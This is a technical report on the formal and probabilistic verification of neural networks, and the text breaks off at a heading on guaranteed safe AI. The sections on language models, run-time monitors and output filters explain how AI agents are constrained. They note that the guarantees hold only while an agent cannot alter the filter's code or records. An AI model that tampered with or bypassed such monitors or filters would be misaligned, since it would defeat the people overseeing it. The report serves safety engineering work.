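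A short trial is the best way to judge whether a particular network can be verified. A provider can compute CROWN bounds for ten or twenty representative properties, then check how many units stay undecided and how far the bounds fall short of a proof. If the shortfall is small, branch and bound has a good chance of finishing the proof. If the shortfall is large and thousands of units stay undecided, the client should consider a smaller input set or a retrained network before paying for longer runs.

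### What provable robustness costs in accuracy

Ladner and colleagues report the accuracy of six image classifiers that represent the current state of the art in certified training. α,β-CROWN tried to verify 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image:

| Dataset and allowed change per pixel value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
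| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Regular | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Regular | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Regular | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Even 83.5% accuracy is lower than the more than 95% that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 can produce. At 8/255, a change of about 3% of the brightness range, the regular network mislabels more than two in five unaltered images and has a proof for only about one in three, which few safety-critical uses could accept.

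In the first row, standard accuracy exceeds certified accuracy by 17.5 percentage points. Timeouts account for 6.6 of those points, and in the remaining cases the verifier found a nearby image that the network labels differently.

At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the regular one, but it isn't necessarily less robust. Because any input that timed out could be robust, the true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the regular one. A client who chose between them by certified accuracy alone might pick the network that is easier to verify rather than the one that is more robust.

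Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 properties timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, the timeouts took about 35 days of computing time.

### Memory

Standard versions of CROWN need the network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds to fit on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units. The weights alone took about 4 GB. Bounding the output for 2,048 input sets at once took nearly 27 GB, which exceeds the memory of the GPU that most competitors used.

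In June 2026 they adapted two techniques from the training of large models to divide this work between two GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the coefficients, which cut peak memory to 13.5 GB per GPU. But their version limits communication between the GPUs by using interval bounds for some hidden units, which is why the final bounds were so loose in the six-layer network mentioned earlier.

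The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the stored weights. Each GPU stores half of every layer, assembles the full layer just before using it, then discards the other half. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds exactly match those from a single GPU. On wide networks, memory use before the calculation fell by 80–90%, but peak use fell by only 34–39% because each GPU still holds all the coefficients. The method also completed a branch-and-bound proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network.

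Early tests of this method suggested a 27-fold advantage. Vorobyov and Ilyushin traced this to settings that gave the one-GPU and two-GPU runs different amounts of work, and they added an option to equalize the workloads. Buyers should check for the same problem when a provider advertises large savings.

During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes that α-CROWN stores for each unit used the most memory. All cases share one copy of the weights, but each case may need its own slopes. Suppose a network has 10,000 undecided units and the verifier processes 100,000 cases together. Storing one slope per unit per case takes 4 GB, and the verifier may need several sets because it can optimise the slopes separately for different bounds. Splitting the weights across more GPUs does not reduce the memory needed for slopes. Processing fewer cases at a time does, but the proof then takes longer.

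### The limits of convex relaxations

Some bounds are loose for mathematical reasons, so more hardware cannot remove every obstacle. The triangle around a ReLU is the smallest convex shape that contains its graph between the input bounds l and u. A method that encloses each unit separately in a convex shape therefore cannot improve on the triangle unless it first tightens l and u.

This matters even for very simple functions. The larger of two inputs can be written as

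max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the maximum is 1. The input to the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so the ReLU's upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives an upper bound of (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5. The input limits of −1 and 1 are already exact, so a faster computer would still return 1.5.

One split solves this example. The output is x₁ when x₁ − x₂ is at least 0 and x₂ otherwise, so it never exceeds 1. But a large network may need a huge number of splits. Cutting planes can also help, and a complete set would give exact bounds, but the number of planes in that set can grow exponentially.

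No relaxation can avoid this trade-off altogether. A relaxation that was always exact and ran in polynomial time would solve an NP-complete problem efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Better relaxations can still make it possible to verify many useful networks, but every fast method will be loose on some networks.

### Verifying a network in parts

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides one large proof into smaller ones. Suppose the first half of a network computes v = h(x), and the second half computes the output g(v). The verifier chooses a condition A on the intermediate values v and proves two statements:

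1. For every allowed input x, h(x) satisfies A.
2. For every v that satisfies A, g(v) satisfies the required property.

Two proofs, one for each half of the network, together prove the property for the whole network. If each half has 30 undecided units, the whole network could have 2⁶⁰ on/off combinations, or about a billion billion. The two separate proofs have to cover at most 2³⁰ each, or about two billion in total. Verifying each half also takes less memory. If a developer later retrains only the second half, the first proof remains valid.

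The hard part is finding A. Suppose we split the previous section's example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), just after the two ReLUs. The condition "each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2" is easy to prove, but it allows y to reach 4, so it is too weak to prove y ≤ 2.5. The condition "the two outputs add up to at most 2" is strong enough, but proving it is at least as hard as the original problem. If the second proof fails, the property may still hold, because the first half may never produce the values that violate it.

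Assume-guarantee verification suits networks with a narrow point, such as those in which an image-processing part passes a single distance estimate to a controller. A condition at that point could then limit the error in the distance. A cut through the middle of an image classifier leaves thousands of intermediate values, and a simple condition on them loses most of the relationships between them that the proof needs. NeuralSAT's developers have published an assume-guarantee method for neural networks, but the competition results do not show how much it contributes to the tool's performance.

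### Probabilistic guarantees for larger vision models

When a tool cannot prove a property, a client may still be able to get a probabilistic guarantee. NNV and its successor n2v include an option for this based on conformal prediction. In a simple version, the tool draws n random inputs from the allowed set, runs the network on each, and scores how close the output comes to violating the property. If the next input comes from the same distribution, the chance that it scores worse than all n is at most 1/(n + 1). With 999 samples, this upper bound is one in 1,000.

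The tool only has to run the network, so undecided units and difficult nonlinearities don't matter. According to NNV's developers, this approach scales better to larger networks and inputs than their exact methods. They cite work on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, so a formal proof would have to bound thousands of outputs.

The guarantee is suitable when disturbances are random and the system can tolerate a known failure rate. An attacker, however, will look for the rare inputs that sampling misses, and a search without access to a network's internals can easily overlook them. In the competition, SobolBox, which combines sampling with numerical optimisation, had 20 seconds per property and found counterexamples for only 203 of the 662 false safeNLP properties, although those networks have just 30 inputs.

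Randomised smoothing offers some protection against attackers on large image classifiers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common label. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and one label appears with probability p greater than ½. No change to the image shorter than

σΦ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and length is the ordinary Euclidean distance. This covers every change within that distance, including those an attacker would choose. The guarantee is probabilistic only because developers have to estimate p by sampling.

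If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the distance is about 1.16. If the change is spread evenly over VGG16's 150,528 inputs, each input can change by less than 1/255. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the client has to deploy that version and run the network hundreds or thousands of times for each image. This may be too slow for a vehicle that has to react within a fraction of a second.

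## What can be proved about large language models

As of December 2026, nobody can prove that a chatbot's answers will always be harmless or correct. Researchers have proved much narrower properties, such as that a small text classifier keeps its decision when its input changes slightly. They have also certified the behaviour of parts of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. For whole models with billions of parameters, they can bound how often one particular prompt leads to a harmful answer.

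Proving that a large language model is safe faces two separate obstacles. First, the proof requires too much computation because of how language models are built and how they generate text. Second, nobody has defined "harmless" or "correct" precisely enough for a verifier to check. Faster computers and better verifiers can reduce only the first obstacle.

### The missing property

Even a simple legal duty is hard to write as a formal property. Ladner and colleagues note that EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks. A proof of compliance would need a formal definition of every text that asks whether the chatbot is human. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, point out that people can ask this in a nearly unlimited number of ways, from "Are you a Robot?" to "Am i texting to a real human?". A program that recognised them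 all would need much of the chatbot's ability to interpret language, and someone would have to verify that program too.

"Harmless" is even harder to specify, because it depends on the reader. The maximum safe dose of a painkiller is useful information for a nurse but dangerous for someone who wants to exceed it. Proving that an answer is "correct" would require a formal record of the facts, which exists for few subjects.

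A common substitute is a classifier that labels text as harmful or harmless. The property to prove is then that the classifier never flags the model's output. This property is precise, but it covers only harm the classifier can detect, and a model that refuses every request would satisfy it.

Some requirements on a language model's output are exact, such as never including a certain password. Ordinary software can enforce these by checking each answer before releasing it, so proving that the network meets them adds little.

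### Why attention loosens the bounds

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an operation called attention, which lets tokens exchange information. It computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token i, the layer

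1. computes a score for each token j by multiplying the entries of qᵢ and kⱼ in pairs, adding the products and dividing by a constant
2. turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into weights with softmax, aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵣ)
3. adds up the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its weight aⱼ.

The first step is difficult for bound propagation because it multiplies q by k, and both depend on the input, so the method has to approximate their product. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, so linear bounds pass through it exactly.

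Suppose q and k each lie between −1 and 1. One valid upper bound is qk ≤ q − k + 1. It is exact at q = −1, k = 1, but at q = 1, k = −1 it gives 3 when the product is −1. A second bound, qk ≤ k − q + 1, has the opposite strengths. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, noticed that the leading earlier method always used the first kind. They combine the two by writing the smaller one as

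q − k + 1 − ReLU(2q − 2k).

A verifier can then choose the slopes for this ReLU as α-CROWN does for ordinary units. Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a small language model. The method gave tighter results on most of the 1,400 tasks but took longer.

The bounds still leave some error, since both give 1 at q = k = 0, where the product is 0. In GPT-2, each attention score adds 64 such products and divides the sum by 8, so an error of 1 in every product becomes an error of 8 in the score. Softmax then takes the exponential of the score, which is off by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000.

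Verifiers also lose precision at the softmax step. With two tokens whose scores each lie between −1 and 1, each weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens have the value 1, the output must be exactly 1, because the weights add up to 1. A verifier that bounds each weight separately doesn't use that constraint, so it can show only that the output lies between about 0.24 and 1.76.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, showed how to compute this step exactly when the verifier has an interval for each score and a fixed value for each token. The output is lowest when the tokens with the lowest values get their highest allowed scores and the rest get their lowest. After sorting the tokens by value, the verifier only has to find the cut-off between the two groups. For 49 tokens, it compares 50 candidates instead of 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion).

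They tested this on small image classifiers that treat patches of a picture as tokens. For a model that tells handwritten zeros from ones using 16 tokens, the share of correctly classified images with a robustness proof rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and a smaller allowed change to the image, it rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. Input length was a bigger problem. In a synthetic test, the share with a proof fell from 18% with four tokens to under 1% with 16 and zero with 32. A page of text usually has several hundred tokens.

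Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no method can get a tighter bound from separate score intervals alone. Tighter bounds therefore require tracking how the scores depend on one another or computing tighter intervals in earlier layers. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounds whose advantage over earlier methods grows with network depth, so there is still room for improvement.

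### Changes of wording are not small changes of numbers

Every point in a pixel-distance ball is a possible picture, but only a limited number of points in the embedding space correspond to real words or sentences, so a similar ball works badly for text. A small ball around one of these points may contain no other. A larger ball contains more real text but also a vast number of points that no text produces, and the verifier has to prove the property for those as well.

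Casadio and colleagues found that as the balls shrank, verifiers could verify more of them, but the proofs covered fewer unseen sentences. Boxes drawn around a sentence and its rephrasings did better on both counts, partly because their shape followed the meaning more closely.

Such boxes can still include sentences with a different meaning. When Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot. A network proved to treat the whole box as questions about the chatbot's identity is therefore guaranteed to misclassify that sentence.

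The safeNLP benchmark in the 2026 competition uses this approach. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a separate network with 128 hidden units classifies them, for instance by whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The verifier analyses only the small network, so it proves nothing about the language model, and a new rephrasing that falls outside the box has no guarantee. Most of the benchmark's properties turned out to be false, but each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that nobody can reliably turn back into a sentence, so developers may not be able to tell whether a user could trigger the failure.

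Checking each rewording separately is possible only for short texts. A 20-word sentence with five acceptable versions of each word has 5²⁰ combinations, about 95 trillion. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead enclose the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a convex hull and let every word vary within its own hull. This covers all the combinations at once, though a proof may fail because of points in a hull that match no word.

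### Why generating text multiplies the cases

A classifier runs once for each input, while a chatbot runs once for each token it writes. On each run, the chatbot computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next run.

If a model always picks the most likely token, its answer to one exact prompt needs no proof, because anyone can run the model and read the result. A proof is useful for a set of prompts, but different prompts may lead to different first tokens, and each first token starts a new case. If the verifier can only narrow each step to two possible tokens, a 100-token answer has up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, which allows even more answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁶⁴⁰ possible 128-token answers.

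One way to handle so many texts is to replace the model with a simpler one, such as a weighted automaton. It has a fixed number of states, and each token it reads moves it between states with certain weights. Mathematicians already have methods for proving properties of such automata over all texts. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) first rewrite a single attention layer as a recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time and updates a running summary. They then fit an automaton to a table of that network's outputs.

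The table has an entry for every pair of texts up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, it would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The automaton also approximates the original layer rather than matching it exactly, so a proof about the automaton applies to the model only if someone bounds the difference. For now the link between the two fields is theoretical, and a provider could not use it on a working language model.

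Long inputs are less of a problem for state-space models such as Mamba, an alternative to transformers that compresses everything it has read into a summary of fixed size. In simplified form, each number h in the summary changes by

new h = a × old h + u,

where a is between 0 and 1 and u depends on the latest tokens. If a = 0.9 and u is always between −0.1 and 0.1, then h can never leave the range −1 to 1, however long the text is.

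Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, used this idea to certify small classifiers for any number of repetitions of a passage, even if each copy is altered differently. One type of model kept more than 80% accuracy when trained for such certificates, but Mamba fell below 78% in two of three training runs. A broader certificate, which covers contexts containing any mixture of tokens from a chosen set, was informative mainly when the set had only one token. The classifiers label the whole text, so the method also avoids the branching that comes with generating an answer.

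### What the GPT-2 certificates cover

Two groups published certificates for GPT-2 in 2026. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies the model's attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. One property it examines is whether a head keeps giving its highest weight to the same token when every number in the input embeddings changes by up to ε.

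Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences with ε = 0.0005, and certified one head on all 60 but the other on only one sentence. The heads' behavior on the unaltered sentences had not shown a gap that large. These first-layer certificates follow from mathematical bounds.

The deeper certificates, including those for the whole network, have a weaker basis. The method approximates several layers by a linear function and adds an allowance for the error. A rigorous formula for this allowance exists, but Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the error from sampled inputs and multiply it by 1.5 for BERT-tiny, a model with about 4 million parameters, or by 2 for GPT-2. They chose these multipliers by comparing the results with attacks. They call all their certificates sound and report that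 attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests. But the true error between the samples could exceed the allowance, so the deeper certificates are strong experimental evidence rather than proofs.

Using the rigorous formula instead would probably eliminate many certificates. On a small artificial transformer with four layers, the rigorous limit was at least 75 times the sampled estimate.

The certified changes are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token, so these certificates do not cover changing even one word. On a larger GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, they certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample. Attacks and sampling found no failure in 90.9% of cases, so many of the uncertified cases may be robust.

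Ladner and Althoff verified a different property of GPT-2. To understand what a language model computes, researchers often train a simpler network to imitate one of its layers using features that people can label, such as "text about pathogens". Ladner and Althoff's proof bounds how far the imitation's output can differ from the original layer's when words are replaced with synonyms. In an early layer, no number in the output could differ by more than 1, about as much as the synonyms changed the layer's own output. The bound was larger in later layers, and attacks confirmed that much of the increase reflected real differences. Ladner and Althoff report the same kind of bound for other models in their study, which includes newer ones with one to two billion parameters.

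Verifiers cannot yet handle all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff treated each layer separately. They ran altered sentences through the model, recorded the values that reached each layer, and verified the layer over the convex hull of those values. A rewording they did not run could produce values outside the hull, which the proof would not cover. Retraining one imitation network cut its verified error by about 90%, but the proof could still guarantee only that two or three of its 20 strongest features would stay the same.

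They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changes GPT-2's prediction of the next token in 21% of cases. The robustness property is false in those cases, so no verifier could prove it. It may also be the wrong property to require, because a good writer might continue two sentences differently if their wording differs.

### Probabilistic guarantees for a prompt

Statistical methods avoid most of these difficulties because they only need to run the model. An evaluator sends the same prompt n times, and a judge labels each answer as harmful or harmless. The Clopper-Pearson method then gives a range for the true probability of a harmful answer. If none of the n answers is harmful, the upper end of the range is

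1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

where 1 − α is the confidence level. For 99% confidence and 10,000 harmless answers, this is about 5.3 in 10,000. The formula differs from the earlier 3/n rule because it uses a higher confidence level and divides the allowed error between the two ends of the range.

A bound of 5.3 in 10,000 is not very reassuring for a popular service, because it still allows about 530 harmful answers if a million people send that prompt.

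The bound also applies only to that prompt, with the same model and settings. An evaluator can also sample prompts from real use, which gives a bound for that mix of prompts but not for prompts an attacker would choose. If the evaluator tests many prompts separately and gives each range 99% confidence, about one range in a hundred may be wrong, so each range needs a higher confidence level for the evaluator to be confident in all of them together.

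The judge's errors also change the result. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the upper bound on harm doubles to about 10.6 in 10,000. To make this correction, the evaluator needs a reliable estimate of the share of harmful answers the judge misses, and that estimate may not hold for new kinds of harmful text.

Sampling is also a poor way to show that rare harm exists. In July 2026, researchers from Oxford, the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and Birmingham published a method for showing this in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues). The method treats the possible answers to one prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The model provides the probability of each branch, and multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the probability of that text.

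The program searches the tree for text that the judge labels harmful, using signals from inside the model to decide where to look first. It then adds up the probabilities of the harmful texts it finds. If it finds two harmful texts that start differently, with probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001, the chance of a harmful answer is at least 0.0003. Missing other harmful texts can only make this figure too low, so the result is a valid lower bound even if the search is poor.

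In one test, the program had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens to examine a three-billion-parameter model. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answer and gave an upper bound of 5.2% on the probability of one. The tree search gave a lower bound of about four in ten million. The true probability could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by more than five orders of magnitude.

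A lower bound on the probability of harm can show that a model is unsafe for a prompt, but it cannot certify that the model is safe. A bound of zero may only mean that the search missed the harmful answers. To get an upper bound from the same tree, the program would have to add up the probabilities of the harmless answers and subtract the total from 1. Proving that harm occurs less than once in a million times would require finding harmless answers with a total probability of more than 99.9999%. This is rarely practical when the model can word a long answer in countless ways.

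The lower bound also depends on the judge. In three experiments, Nazeri and colleagues used a short list of forbidden terms, including the name of an ordinary networking tool. Such a list can flag a harmless answer and miss a harmful one that uses other words. The method also assumes that text stays harmful whatever follows it, but an answer might quote a dangerous claim to reject it. A client should therefore ask to read the texts that were counted as harmful. The search requires access to the model's internal values and probabilities, whereas Clopper-Pearson requires only the model's answers.

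### Compact proofs from understanding a model

Another approach is to work out how a model performs a task through mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, and use that explanation to shorten the proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, applied this approach to small transformers with one attention layer that read several numbers and output the largest.

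A model that reads four numbers, each with 64 possible values, has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A brute-force proof runs the model on all of them. Suppose researchers discover that the model attends more to larger numbers and copies whichever number receives the most attention. A program can then check how much more attention the larger number receives in each of the 4,096 pairs, and separately check that the copying works. Combining these results gives a bound for all 16.8 million inputs with far less computation.

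The bound is usually on accuracy, for example that the model is right on at least 90% of inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes the model's weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The program checks the explanation against the weights, so if the program is sound, a wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but cannot make it false. The strength of the bound is therefore also a test of the explanation.

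Whatever the explanation leaves out weakens the proof. Suppose the right answer leads by a score of 1, and 12 unexplained parts of the model can each change that lead by up to 0.1. The proof has to allow for all 12 pushing the wrong way, which would total 1.2 and reverse the answer. If their effects were random and independent, they would typically total about 0.35 at most, and the model would nearly always be right. Gross and colleagues call these unexplained effects "structureless errors" and say the way they accumulate is a key obstacle. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case limits with estimates of typical behaviour, but these would no longer cover every input.

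Their models lacked the feed-forward layers and normalisation that ordinary language models have. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have since worked on the same method, according to *Evaluating Explanations*. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) applies a related approach to individual circuits, the parts of a transformer that perform one task. A solver checks claims about a circuit, such as that a certain connection is necessary, over a finite set of inputs and a few candidate output tokens. This can turn an informal explanation into a proved statement about that task, but it does not prove anything about the model's behaviour on other inputs.

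### Are the obstacles temporary?

Ladner and Althoff are optimistic about verifying a whole language model. They propose computing the set of values each layer outputs and passing it to the next, but they say the tools do not scale to the full model "yet". Zhang and colleagues show that certificates can reach further into pretrained models than they could with earlier set-based methods, though partly by estimating errors. Verifiers are also getting easier to build. Two developers using an AI coding assistant built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in about two months.

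Agarwal and colleagues are more pessimistic and describe a "fundamental computational barrier". If a verifier can only send texts to a model and read the answers, it may have to try every text to be certain. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. This argument doesn't apply to verifiers that read the model's weights, because they can cover many inputs with one calculation. Agarwal and colleagues also accept that proof is feasible for sets of inputs with a compact formal description. Nazeri and colleagues argue more cautiously that existing formal methods do not readily apply to language models, and they use probabilities instead, as *Bounding the Black Box* does.

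The optimists have the better argument about scaling verification to larger models, at least for classifiers and short inputs, since bounds for attention are still improving. But much work remains, because the GPT-2 certificates cover less than a tenth of the distance to a different word. Better verifiers can't prove a property that is false, as it often is for synonyms in GPT-2, and they don't define what counts as harmful.

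A client who needs a proof soon should look for a smaller component with a more clearly defined task. Ladner and colleagues mention one option, a verified classifier that screens text before it reaches a larger model. Another is to verify the software that limits what the model's output can do. Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI extend this idea to whole systems.

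## Verifying the system around the model

When a model is too large to verify, developers can try to prove properties of the system that contains it. A proof that a vehicle always stops before an obstacle is worth more to a buyer than a proof about the network that drives it. The proof about the vehicle may not depend on the network, but it does depend on assumptions about sensors and the physical world.

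### Why a proof about the network alone can mislead

A controller runs repeatedly, and each decision affects its next input. Engineers call this a closed loop. Small errors that a property allows can then add up. Let e be a car's distance from its intended path in metres, and suppose the verified controller adds at most 0.05 to it at each step:

new e ≤ a × old e + 0.05.

The factor a describes how the car and controller together respond to an existing error. In each of the following cases, the car starts on the path and the limit is 0.05 per step. If a is 0.9, e never exceeds 0.5. If a is 1, e can reach 5 after 100 steps. If a is 1.1, the bound after 100 steps is almost 7 kilometres, which is too large to be useful.

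The ten ACAS Xu properties described earlier cover only single advisories, but advisories that each look reasonable can be unsafe in combination. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that a safety proof has to include the aircraft's dynamics.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop, under assumptions that favour the system:

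- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The aircraft using ACAS Xu also keeps a constant speed and receives a new advisory every second.
- It follows each advisory immediately and exactly, turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.
- Its sensors are perfect.

The aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart. The system fails if they come within 500 feet horizontally once they have lost vertical separation.

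Bak and Tran worked backwards from these failures. They divided all the unsafe situations into about 1.27 million small sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to check whether they would have given the advisory that led there. They repeated this until no earlier state remained or the aircraft were back at their starting distance. To keep the number of runs finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, so one run covered every state that rounded to the same values.

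The search usually found a failure in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the same way without the rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder when the system turned it back into danger. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Both angles describe the same direction, and Bak and Tran suspect the jump caused the failure.

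A check of 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes, proved that a version of the system with rounded inputs was safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covers only that version, so a developer would have to deploy it to rely on the proof. The original system could fail at 964 feet per second.

Simulation would probably have missed that case. In 150 million random encounters with changing vertical separation, Bak and Tran found only about seven failures, none with the aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second. The networks were an early prototype, so these results do not show that equipment now in service is unsafe.

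### Reachability analysis of the controller and the machine

The usual way to analyse a closed loop runs forwards:

1. Choose a set of starting states, such as every position and speed within certain ranges.
2. Use a verifier to bound every command the network could give in those states.
3. Use equations for the machine's motion to compute a set that contains every state it could reach by the next decision.
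4. Check that this set contains no unsafe state, then repeat from step 2.

Each round adds approximation error, and the next round starts from the enlarged set. Splitting the starting set reduces the error but takes time. Bak and Tran cite an earlier analysis of a simpler collision-avoidance system that took 227 processor-hours, even with both aircraft's speeds fixed. Their own method analyzed larger networks at the same speeds in about a minute on 128 virtual processors, or roughly two processor-hours, but again only for rounded inputs.

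Forward analysis usually covers a limited number of steps. To prove safety over unlimited time, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a control envelope, a rule that states which actions are safe in each situation. A theorem prover first shows that a machine will stay safe forever if it always obeys the rule. A verifier then checks that the network always chooses an allowed action. This check covers only single decisions, as in the vancomycin example, so the verifier does not have to follow the machine through time. In networks that tell pilots to climb or descend, the method found unsafe behaviour for six of the possible previous advisories. Each analysis took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours.

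Contracts can combine such results in larger systems. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) looks for regions of the input space where a network provably avoids wrong labels, then passes those guarantees to a standard tool that checks the rest of the system. For ACAS Xu, it found 177 such regions, and in 125 of them the network provably avoids every wrong label. The guarantees don't apply outside these regions, so the proof for the whole system has to allow for any output there.

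All these analyses assume that the equations cover the machine's real behaviour and that sensor error and disturbances such as wind stay within stated limits. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) explains that ACAS Xu computes its inputs from a transponder and from sensors such as radar and cameras. A proof that starts from the computed distance and angle does not establish whether the camera detected the other aircraft.

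### A fallback controller that takes over

Developers can avoid analysing the network by pairing it with a simple fallback controller that they can verify. A run-time monitor checks the machine's state and hands control to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the machine safe. Engineers call this a simplex architecture.

Suppose a large model drives a shuttle bus towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback is to brake fully. The monitor runs every T seconds. The bus is travelling at speed v, can accelerate at no more than A and can brake at B or better. In the worst case, the model accelerates as hard as possible until the next check, so the distance needed to stop is

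vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

At 10 m/s, with T = 0.1 s, A = 2 m/s² and B = 4 m/s², this comes to about 14 metres. The monitor lets the model drive only while the measured distance exceeds that figure plus the largest possible sensor error. The bus can then still stop in time, whatever the model does before the next check. Repeating the argument at every check proves that the bus never hits the obstacle.

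The proof does not use the model's weights, so it still holds after retraining and works for a model of any size. But it depends heavily on the other numbers, such as the braking rate. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 2 m/s², the bus needs 27 metres to stop. A monitor that switched at 14 metres would let it hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. If it relies on the same camera network as the driving model, both can miss the same pedestrian, which is a good reason to give the monitor a separate sensor such as radar.

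Some systems have no safe fallback. An aircraft in flight can't stop the way a bus can, and Bak and Tran point out that no avoidance system can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that is trying to collide. A cautious monitor may also interrupt so often that the product becomes useless, though ordinary testing can measure how often it interrupts.

### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter checks a model's inputs or outputs. An input filter can reject sensor readings outside the range for which the model was verified. An output filter can block a forbidden command or replace it with the nearest allowed one. Either filter can be a short conventional program, which existing tools can verify.

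Output filters suit language models that act through other software. Suppose an AI agent pays invoices, and a filter allows only payments of up to £100 to approved suppliers. If the filter checks each payment separately, the agent could make 1,000 payments of £99. A better filter keeps a running total and blocks any payment that would take the day's spending above £500. A developer can prove that this limit holds for every possible sequence of requests, including those from an agent an attacker controls.

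This guarantee assumes that every payment passes through the filter, that the agent can't alter the filter's code or records, and that the list of suppliers is correct. The filter cannot check whether an approved supplier delivered the goods, because its inputs don't include that information.

Blocking an output must also be safe. Refusing a payment is usually safe, but discarding a braking command is not. Filters on moving machines therefore need the same kind of analysis as fallback controllers, with the same assumptions about sensors and motion.

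### Outputs that come with a proof

A system can also require its model to supply a proof certificate with each answer. The system uses the answer only if a small checker accepts the certificate, so nobody has to trust the model or understand how it found the answer. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that this suits language models because, although a model may write nonsense, the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

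For a controller, the certificate might be a function V that gives every state of the machine a number of at least 0. The checker confirms two conditions:

- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any state, the average value of V one step later is no higher than its current value.

Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale. If both conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of V at the start. A starting value of 0.001 limits that risk to one in 1,000, however long the system runs. Finding V may take extensive searching, but the checker does not have to simulate future states.

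To compute the averages, the checker needs a model of how the machine moves, what errors its sensors make, and how likely each disturbance is. If strong gusts of wind are more common than the model assumes, a valid certificate can greatly understate the real risk. The system also needs a safe default for when no acceptable certificate arrives in time.

### Guaranteed safe AI

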